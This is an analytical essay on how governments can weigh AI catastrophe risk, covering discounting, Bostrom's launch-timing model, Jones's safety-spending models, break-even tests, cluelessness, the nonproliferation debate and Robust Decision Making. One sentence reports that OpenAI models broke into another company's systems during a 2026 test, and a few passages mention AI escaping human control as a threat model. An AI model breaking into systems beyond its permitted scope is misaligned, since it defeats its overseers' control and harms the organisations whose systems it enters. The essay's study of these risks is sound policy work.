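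People who expect AI to be the last great danger can argue that risk will fall steeply afterwards, since safe and very capable AI might help to prevent wars and pandemics. But this assumes that one success would keep humanity safe for good. The prospect of a steep fall can also support haste. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it temporarily raised the risk, because richer societies would spend more on safety. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that this argument depends on safety research reducing the risk quickly.

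### Counting only people alive today

The case for preventing a catastrophe can be made by counting only people alive today. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives on average. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. They think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument as a guide, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

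If only people alive today count, however, the benefits that AI might bring them count too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In the paper's simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years or so on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the risk of failure is *x*, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97 percent.

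That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, *x* would have to be below 33 percent. If people discounted their own future years at 3 percent, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The 1,400-year figure is also no better supported than the danger. Nobody has seen AI stop people from ageing, so the benefit Bostrom describes rests on a structural argument too.

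Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety improves. On his simplest assumptions, about 2.5 percent of the population would die during another year of waiting, so the wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of launching by enough to make up for those deaths. Someone who gives future generations full weight would instead compare the reduction with the chance that something else wipes out humanity during that year, for example Stern's 0.1 percent.

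| Who counts, and how | Reduction in launch risk that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---:|
| People alive today, no discounting | 1.9 percentage points |
| People alive today, 3% discounting | 1.3 percentage points |
| The same, if life after a launch is twice as good | 2.9 percentage points |
| All future generations | 0.08 percentage points |

Discounting makes waiting more attractive if AI only lengthens life, because most of the extra years lie far ahead, but less attractive if AI also makes life much better, because people want the improvement soon. Whether we count only people alive today or all future generations matters far more than the discount rate. It changes the required reduction by a factor of about 24, because a year in which 2.5 percent of people die is a disaster for them but hardly affects how long humanity lasts.

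Bostrom's paper drew strong objections. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version on LessWrong, complained that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem and that people would still quote it in support of acceleration. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't on its own imply any particular policy. His models also treat a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random fifth of the population. Many people would consider the first worse, and the loss of future generations is only one of the reasons.

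### What survives every reasonable rate?

Moderately priced safeguards against a catastrophe that could come within a few decades pass the test at both Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's, whether or not future generations count, provided there is at least a few percent chance that the safeguards are needed. If that chance is one in a million and only people alive today count, the safeguards fail at any discount rate.

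The case for testing a very capable system before releasing it, and for being able to delay the release, also depends little on the weight given to the future. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and in many of his scenarios the best policy still includes a pause of a few months or years once such a system exists, because researchers could then study the system itself and quickly make it safer. In his model with safety tests, the length of the pause depends on the test results. People who give weight to future generations have even more reason to want the tests, though they would insist on a lower risk before release.

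A halt lasting decades has no such broad support. With the death rate in Bostrom's simplest model, about 71 percent of people now alive would die during a fifty-year halt, many of them from diseases that AI might have cured. Someone who counts only present people would accept such a halt only if the initial risk was very high and fell greatly during it. Someone who gives future generations equal weight could accept it for a much smaller reduction in risk, but under Thorstad's result, that reduction is very valuable only if humanity is much safer afterwards.

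## How likely must catastrophe be for a policy to be worth its cost?

A government that can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe can still calculate how high that probability would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. In a break-even analysis, officials set the policy's cost equal to its expected benefit and solve for the probability. They then consider whether the evidence makes it reasonable to think the true probability is higher.

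In the payoff table, safeguards have a higher expected payoff than no special rules if the chance that they are necessary is above about 0.92 percent. They do 10 units worse if they are unnecessary and 1,080 units better if they are necessary.

The threshold for a long halt is much higher. Compared with safeguards, a halt gains 1,020 units if only a halt suffices and loses 70 if AI is safe anyway, so it does better only if the chance that nothing less suffices is above about 6.4 percent. If the other possibility is instead that safeguards are needed and sufficient, the halt loses 60 and the threshold is about 5.6 percent. These figures assume that the halt itself is safe. A 5 percent chance that it ends in disaster raises the threshold from 6.4 to about 11 percent.

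The same qualitative argument can therefore support safeguards but not a halt. Suppose someone accepts a six-step argument for catastrophe and gives each step a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of catastrophe without any rules is then about 4.7 percent. If safeguards would prevent half of these catastrophes and only a halt would prevent the rest, safeguards would lower the chance by about 2.3 percentage points, and a halt would lower it by about 2.3 more. The first reduction is more than enough to justify safeguards, but the second is much too small to justify a halt.

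Both thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe counted as −10,000 instead of −1,000, they would fall to about 0.1 and 0.7 percent. The halt's threshold would still be about seven times as high as the other, because a halt gives up about seven times as much when AI is safe.

### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, tells them how in Circular A-4. When effects that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important, the 2003 version recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, in which the agency asks how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

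The circular also covers cases in which scientists disagree so strongly that an agency can't say how likely each scenario is. According to Farber, it lets the agency present several plausible scenarios without probabilities, along with any information that helps judge qualitatively which is most likely. He complains that it doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency could, for example, calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to change the choice of policy.

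The 2003 version appears to be in force again. OMB (2023) replaced it with a revised circular in November 2023. In an executive order published on 6 February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump directed OMB to revoke the revision and restore the old text. OMB did so on 12 February, and the White House list of its memoranda showed no further change to the circular as of July 2026.

An AI rule that passes a break-even test could still face obstacles in other parts of the same executive order. Unless a law prevents it, an agency that proposes a new regulation has to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. The order also caps the total cost of new regulations without counting their benefits, though it exempts regulations concerned with national security. The circular applies only to agency regulations, as Phillips-Robins notes, so Congress could enact safeguards or a halt without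 this analysis.

### Lives and dollars

To do the calculation in money, an agency needs a value for preventing a death. American agencies commonly use $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The figure is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that, together, would be expected to prevent one death.

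At $10 million per life, the death of all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion policy is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least $10 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 3 in a million. This is an absolute reduction, for example from 1 percent to 0.9997 percent. A reduction of that size saves 1,000 American lives on average, and the calculation excludes people in other countries and all future generations.

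How demanding this is depends on the policy's cost and the size of the original risk. The table uses two median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, both from the 2022 forecasting tournament: 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

| Cost of the policy | Required cut, in percentage points | Share of a 3% risk | Share of a 0.38% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
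| $10 billion | 0.0003 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03 | 1% | 8% |
| $10 trillion | 0.3 | 10% | 77% |

On either estimate, a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it removed even a thousandth of the risk. The two groups of forecasters could easily agree to pay for it if they thought it would have any real effect. A $10 trillion policy, which would cost about a third of what the country produces in a year, would have to remove a tenth of the risk if the experts are right and more than three quarters of it if the superforecasters are.

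Some officials object to putting a monetary value on health and lives. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing so for the health benefits of reducing certain emissions. The agency argued that its usual method made the estimates seem more certain than they were, while critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. An official who dislikes the $10 million figure can express the threshold in lives instead, by asking whether $10 billion is too much to pay to save 1,000 people on average.

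### How much risk is growth worth?

Break-even analysis can also be used to decide whether AI's benefits are worth its dangers. In the 2024 paper "The AI Dilemma", Jones imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept.

The answer depends heavily on *η*, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. As a simplified example, suppose people have 40 years left to live, don't discount the future, and value those 40 years at 180 times their annual consumption, the ratio that Jones uses for an average American. If AI doesn't kill them at the start, their consumption grows by 10 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which they would still be better off on average with AI.

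| How fast extra consumption loses value | No growth without AI | 2% growth without AI | 2% growth without AI, and AI adds 10 years of life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *η* = 1 | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| *η* = 2 | 14% | 8% | 27% |
| *η* = 3 | 9% | 4% | 23% |

When *η* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so people who expect to become very rich will accept a large risk. When *η* is 2, even unlimited wealth could make a year of life only about 22 percent better than it is today, and when *η* is 3, only about 11 percent better. With so little to gain from growth, people will accept much less risk. Since the choice of *η* is partly ethical, people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree about whether a 10 percent risk is acceptable.

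The second column shows that the acceptable risk is lower if the economy would grow anyway. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, reaches the same conclusion. The last column shows that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a finding Jones calls surprising. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Bostrom's 97 percent threshold was so high for the same reason.

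### How much should a country spend on safety?

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. In his model, they divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. His baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1 percent if people spend nothing on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part.
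- A life is worth $10 million, *η* is 2, and people discount the future at about 1 percent a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---:|
| None | 15.8% |
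| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

All of these amounts are enormous, but Jones's equations imply that the best amount is zero if the risk is below about 0.24 percent and his other baseline assumptions hold. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 1 percent but spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

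The value of *η* matters much less here than in the model of growth. Setting it to 1 or 3 in the same equations, with the value of a life still at $10 million, changes the best level of spending only to about 18 or 14 percent of GDP, respectively. People in this model give up a modest part of their income, so how much they would enjoy being ten times richer makes little difference.

Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them.

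This average depends on the ranges Jones chose. He made every risk between 0 and 2 percent equally likely, so a risk of 0.12 percent or less comes up in only 6 percent of runs. Yet 0.12 percent was the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe over the whole period to 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. The range for the effectiveness of spending has even less evidence behind it, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

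Jones also compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that a rich country can bear costs on that scale. He admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount, and people could see Covid-19 killing their neighbours, which made the sacrifice easier to demand.

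His model is a better argument for a large research budget than for a halt. It assumes people can buy more safety while AI arrives on schedule, and leaves out what they would lose if AI arrived later. Even a research budget helps only if there are people and projects that can turn the money into safety, and a government that suddenly had 8 percent of GDP to spend on AI safety would probably waste much of it.

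### The trouble with low thresholds

Break-even analysis still requires an estimate of how much the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, which structural arguments about the danger don't provide. The 3 in a million in the money example is that reduction, not the probability itself. If a licensing rule drove development to a country with fewer rules and so raised the risk by 3 in a million, it would add an expected loss of $10 billion to the rule's cost.

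A policy's visible cost may also be only a small part of its total cost. About three million Americans die every year. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $10 billion but delays by one year an AI system that would have prevented one in a hundred of those deaths. The delay results in 30,000 deaths, a loss of $300 billion at the usual value per life, and raises the break-even reduction in risk from 3 to about 90 in a million. That is still small, but an analyst who counted only the companies' expenses would set it 30 times too low.

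When the threshold is very low, asking whether the true value is higher may be a weak test, because people have little feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The college graduates in titotal's example typically put the chance of extinction from AI at 2 percent or at 1 in 30 million, depending on how the researchers asked. A $10 billion policy would need to remove only about one part in 7,000 of the risk if the chance is 2 percent, but if it is 1 in 30 million, removing the whole risk would be worth only about $113 million.

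A low threshold also lets too many proposals through. If 1,000 safety programmes each cost $10 billion, and supporters claimed that each lowered the risk by 4 in a million, every one would pass individually. Together they would cost $10 trillion, and their claimed reductions would total 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk on the superforecasters' estimate. Officials can catch this mistake by comparing the total claimed reduction with the initial risk. They also need to rank the programmes by risk reduction per dollar, because passing a break-even test shows only that a programme is better than doing nothing.

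Phillips-Robins raises a related objection to people who would take precautions only against dangers above some minimum plausibility. He argues that the right minimum differs from one danger to another. A 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable even if a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Break-even analysis can supply these minimums, since it bases each one on the possible harm and the cost of preventing it, but it can't show that a danger exceeds its minimum.

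## How can one tell whether a policy lowers the risk?

A break-even calculation shows how large a reduction in risk would justify a policy's cost, but not whether the policy reduces the risk. A policy meant to prevent a catastrophe might have no effect, or might make the catastrophe more likely.

Restrictions on advanced AI models are a good test case, because supporters and opponents each think the other side's policy is dangerous. A government might require a licence to train the most capable models, or forbid developers to release them openly. In an open release, a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

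| What the restriction changes | Risk falls if | Risk rises if |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | researchers use the extra time to make systems safer | only careful developers slow down, and careless ones take the lead |
| Number of developers | governments can watch the few that remain | those few gain power that nobody can check, or one leak undoes everything |
| Access to models | attackers can't get equally good models elsewhere | hospitals, software companies and safety researchers lose tools they need |

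A restriction also gives up some of AI's benefits, including help against other dangers such as pandemics.

All of these mechanisms are plausible, so whether the policy lowers the risk depends on how large each effect is. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe without a restriction is 10 percent. Six percentage points come from people misusing widely available models, and four from leading companies losing control of their own. A restriction raises the risk from loss of control to five points, because the remaining companies face less outside scrutiny. If it also prevents half of the misuse, the total risk falls to 8 percent. If it prevents only a tenth, because most attackers find models elsewhere, the total rises to 10.4 percent. The restriction lowers the total risk only if it prevents more than a sixth of the misuse.

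The threshold would still be a sixth if every risk in the example were a hundred times smaller. Experts could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still not know whether the restriction helps, because that depends on where the risk comes from and how people respond to the restriction.

### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue in detail against "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open release. They doubt that governments can enforce such policies for long, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, the cost of building them keeps falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing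 rule.

They also think nonproliferation creates new dangers. If thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping models scarce has few other defences if somebody leaks one. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

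Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They describe most of the measures they recommend as "no regret" policies that help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. They treat open releases and competition among developers separately, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing openness and competition cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

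In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis of AI risk partly because the consequences of each policy are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Yet they tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation, and they believe that, with limited exceptions, such measures make AI risks worse in the long run, which is itself a forecast about direction. In their 2024 essay, they asked forecasters to support their estimates with similar past cases, a tested theory or a relevant track record. Nobody has any of these for predicting what would happen if the world restricted, or failed to restrict, machines more capable than people.

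They could reply, often correctly, that predicting a direction takes less evidence than estimating a probability. An engineer can know that a thicker beam is safer without knowing how likely the thinner one is to break. But a restriction raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others, so its net effect depends on the sizes of these effects, and estimating those is as hard as the forecasting they criticise. Their view of who bears the burden of proof doesn't help either, because it isn't evidence that a restriction would raise the risk.

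Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also comes from technologies that people controlled. Worms and software flaws are good precedents for criminals misusing AI, but poor ones for an AI that acts against everyone. They expect that danger to stay small, because an organisation would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and would shut it down if it behaved badly. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 partly fit this expectation, since they misbehaved during a test, but the test did not keep them out of another company's systems.

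Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Nonproliferation fails this test because, by their account, it could contain a superintelligence but would make ordinary misuse worse. Open release fails it too, because a government that encouraged open releases and then changed its mind could stop new ones but couldn't recall the old ones. Their test therefore supports the "no regret" policies much better than it supports choosing open release over restriction.

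Even some of the "no regret" policies, such as more funding for research on AI risks, could do harm if Nielsen is right that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities.

### A few months

The writer Derek Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules against selling some products. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

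Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical argument is that restricting AI delays the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. Nuclear nonproliferation worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government would need ever greater control over what people may build and publish to achieve more than a short delay.

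Kapoor and Narayanan are less opposed to restriction here than in their earlier essay. They concede that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months can help a lot if someone uses it to repair vulnerable systems, but hardly at all otherwise, so the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether the restriction lowers the risk.

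Historical cases don't settle the question either. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite. Terrorists used it widely after its invention, and Americans accepted more government surveillance as a result. Someone who already fears restriction will find the encryption case more relevant, while someone who already fears AI will prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons.

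Some readers also reject the premise of *AI as Normal Technology* but accept some of its advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the original paper's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is so unusual. If adversaries are improving their means of attack, the United States and its allies can't safely slow down their defences. But the reply also says the West should keep control over the technology's direction, which is hard to combine with giving the best models to everyone. People who oppose the same restriction can therefore disagree about what should replace it.

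### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Philosophers call a more general version of this problem "cluelessness". Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee, and some may matter far more than the ones people planned for. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of the problem from a serious one.

Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. You both arrive everywhere slightly later that day, and so do some of the people you meet. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's actions will affect other people for centuries. These effects don't fade, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an action has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero. You therefore can't know whether helping her will turn out for the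 best.

You can still have a good reason to help. Helping her might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. These possibilities change the expected value of both choices by the same amount, so you can ignore them and act on the benefit you can foresee. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness.

In "complex" cluelessness, there are definite reasons to expect large effects in each of two opposite directions, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, we have no grounds for assuming that good and bad effects are equally likely and ignoring them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues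 that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Officials can ignore some effects of a restriction on AI models. Creating a licensing office will change who meets whom and which children are born, but so will not creating it. They can't ignore the effects of concentrating power in a few companies and of spreading dangerous tools widely, because these arise through separate mechanisms and a government can't assume that they cancel out.

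Greaves considers the simple reply that officials should settle on their own probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value. She allows that this may be correct. In the invented example, an official who thinks the restriction would prevent a quarter of the misuse would adopt it, while one who thinks it would prevent a tenth would not. But if both have equally good reasons for their figures, neither has an argument that should persuade the other.

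*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) explores what follows if people use a set of probabilities instead. Under the "maximality rule", you may choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. Mogensen compares the bed-net charity, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children for an average of about $7,500 each. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the nets. But if the long-run effects are large and uncertain enough, some probabilities in the set favour the nets and others favour the wishes. The rule then allows someone who cares only about doing the most good to choose either.

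Now suppose a government thinks that its restriction could prevent anywhere from a tenth to a half of the misuse. If it prevents a tenth, the restriction raises the risk by 0.4 percentage points, and if it prevents half, it lowers the risk by 2 points. If the government judges only by this risk, the maximality rule permits it either to restrict or not. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require the government to prefer one option when the evidence doesn't support a preference. But when there are more than two options, the rule can permit one that isn't the best on any of the probabilities being considered, which Mogensen regards as its main fault.

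Evidence that similar restrictions always prevented at least a fifth of the misuse would settle the choice. Officials have no way to get comparable evidence about whether a few powerful companies would make the world better or worse three centuries from now. Mogensen's result therefore threatens policies justified by their effects on the distant future much more than those justified by their effects over the next few decades.

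### How quickly does influence fade?

Distant effects would matter less if present actions soon stopped making a predictable difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built a model to find out how quickly that would have to happen. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that adds 10,000 years of healthy life in total, which he counts as one unit of value. The other reduces the risk that humanity will be gone in 1,000 years, for example through research on pandemics.

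He starts with a deliberately low estimate of what the research achieves. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour for 1,000 years to survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by *p* = 2 × 10^−14.

Later events can cancel this gain. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new civilisation might have replaced it anyway. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the research still makes a difference *t* years after the first 1,000 is e^(−*rt*). If humanity stays on Earth and produces *v* units of value a year, the gain over all later years is roughly *pv*/*r*. Tarsney sets *v* at 600,000, so the research does more good than the health programme only if *r* is below about 0.000000012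 a year, or one event in 80 million years. If humanity spreads to other stars, the value at stake grows with the volume of space it occupies, and *r* only has to be below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years.

| Events that wipe out the gain | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles other stars |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
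| One in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| One in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The health programme is worth 1 in every row. Nobody knows which row is right, but Tarsney shows that a small probability of a favourable row is enough to make the research worth more. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity will settle other stars and, given that it does, one chance in a thousand that the rate will be at most one event in a million years, the research is worth at least 47 units. His main result is that the case for improving the distant future holds even though influence fades over time, if people maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, it holds only because of tiny chances of enormous gains, which many people refuse to act on.

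Tarsney's model doesn't help to decide whether a policy lowers the risk, because he assumes that the policy does. He sets aside harmful side effects, and mentions in a footnote that *p* could be negative. If it is, every figure in the table for the research becomes a loss of the same size. If a measure has a 60 percent chance of raising humanity's chance of survival by *p* and a 40 percent chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of *p*. If the chances were reversed, the measure would be harmful on average. Being wrong about whether a policy helps or harms matters more when its influence lasts longer.

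### Near effects, stated mechanisms and real alternatives

A government could try to avoid the problem by counting only near-term, traceable effects. This would still include an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, and it would make mistakes easier to find. For example, inspectors can check within a year whether a licensing rule has kept a dangerous model away from criminals.

But remote effects can be large even when nobody can trace them. Leaving them out can also favour one side. A company loses sales as soon as a restriction takes effect, while nobody can point to the catastrophe that the restriction prevented. On the other hand, a gradual concentration of power may do great harm long before anyone can prove what caused it. Counting near effects is a good way to learn whether a policy is working, but it isn't enough to judge all of the policy's consequences.

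Narayanan and Kapoor suggest counting the evidence a policy would produce as one of its effects. Even this consideration counts both for and against open release, because outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, but it is easier to monitor how people use a closed one.

Preferring reversible measures also helps, because it limits the harm if a policy turns out to raise the risk. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule, though officials and companies that gain power from the rule may resist.

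The most useful requirement is that supporters state how a measure is supposed to work and what would show that it has failed. "Restriction makes AI safer" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that developers will give a new model to software companies and hospitals three months before anyone else, that these defenders will use it to find and repair flaws, and that attackers won't have an equally good model by then. If attackers get one after three weeks, or the hospitals repair nothing, the measure has failed. Such tests don't show what happens over centuries, but they let people check part of the argument that the measure lowers the risk.

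Supporters should also compare the measure with what would really happen without it. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience would protect people better than restriction, but they say that it requires many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. Suppose a resilience programme would prevent 40 percent of misuse, but there is only one chance in four that anyone will fund it and run it well. It would then prevent 10 percent on average, and a restriction that prevents 20 percent might be better, depending on its side effects. Supporters of restriction likewise can't assume that every country will join and every company will obey.

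A government can also combine the two by using a short restriction to give defenders time. Whether that works depends on how long attackers need to obtain an equally capable model and how long defenders need to prepare, both of which officials can estimate from experience. If attackers need six months and hospitals need a year to repair their systems, the hospitals will be exposed for six months unless the government pays for faster repairs.

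## How can policies be tested against scenarios and revised as evidence arrives?

Officials who give hospitals early access to a new AI model can estimate how long repairs will take and when attackers will have an equally capable model, but this year's estimates may not hold for next year's models. They can test a policy against every combination of figures they consider possible, rather than design it around the most likely ones, and revise it where it fails. They can also decide in advance what to do if the figures turn out badly.

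### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer it as an alternative to planning for one best-estimate future. The analysts work in a loop:

1. List the possible policies, the uncertain facts that could matter, and the results that would count as failure.
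2. Use a computer model to run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those facts.
3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Redesign the policies to cope with those conditions, and run them again.
5. Show the people who must decide which trade-offs remain.

In Robust Decision Making, analysts start with a policy and work out what would have to be true for it to fail. People then have to judge only whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, whereas ranking policies by expected value requires probabilities from the start. The goal is a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. Some analysts measure robustness by regret, as in minimax regret, and others count the futures in which a policy meets a minimum standard.

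RAND researchers used the method in a study of the Colorado River that the US Bureau of Reclamation completed in 2012. Nearly 40 million people depend on the river for water. The researchers took 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, based on historical records, tree rings and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. One failure they looked for was the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level. This typically happened if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million over the driest eight years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

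The flow over the past century had averaged about 15 million acre-feet, so people could take the danger seriously without trusting a climate model. The researchers then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. All four reduced the number of failures, but none eliminated them.

To see how redesign works in the hospital example, suppose attackers need 1 to 12 months to get an equally capable model, and hospitals need 1 to 12 months to finish their repairs. Counting in whole months gives 144 possible futures, and the policy succeeds in those where the hospitals take no longer than the attackers.

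| Policy | Successes, out of 144 | When it still fails |
|---|---:|---|
| Early access for hospitals | 78 | Hospitals take longer than attackers |
| The same, plus money that halves repair times | 114 | Hospitals would have taken more than twice as long as attackers |
| The same, plus security that doubles attackers' time | 132 | Hospitals would have taken more than four times as long as attackers |

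The share of futures in which a policy succeeds depends on which futures the analyst includes, so the first policy's 78 successes don't mean that it has a 54 percent chance of working. If the analyst had let the attackers' time run up to 24 months, the same policy would have succeeded in 77 percent of the futures. The last column is more useful because it shows when the policies fail. With all three measures, the policy fails only if attackers would have needed just one or two months without the extra security and hospitals would have needed much longer. Officials can ask security experts whether that is plausible. They still have to decide whether preventing the remaining twelve failures is worth the cost of another measure, which depends on how likely those failures are.

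### What people have tried for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for AI governance but doesn't carry out an analysis with it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author knows of nobody who has run this kind of large computer exploration for AI governance. People have instead written a few detailed scenarios, played simulation games, and forecast dates and probabilities.

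The LessWrong author thinks a few scenarios can't cover enough possibilities. China might blockade Taiwan to stop exports of computer chips, blockade it to stop imports of chipmaking materials, or invade. Taiwan's chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left idle because workers stay at home. Those three actions and four outcomes give twelve combinations, without counting the possible American and Dutch government responses. A computer can test a policy against all of them.

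But the computer needs a model that connects a policy to its results. The Colorado researchers could use a model of reservoirs, whose behaviour engineers understand well. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI might escape human control, so thousands of simulated escapes would mainly show what the model's designers assumed. The method looks more promising for narrower questions, such as chip supplies or the speed of repairs. It also needs a good range of options, because analysts have little to redesign if a government will consider only a long halt or no rules at all.

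A shared model could also create a new danger. The LessWrong author points out that if several policy institutes rely on the same model, they may all miss the same problem, whereas institutes that plan separately tend to make different mistakes.

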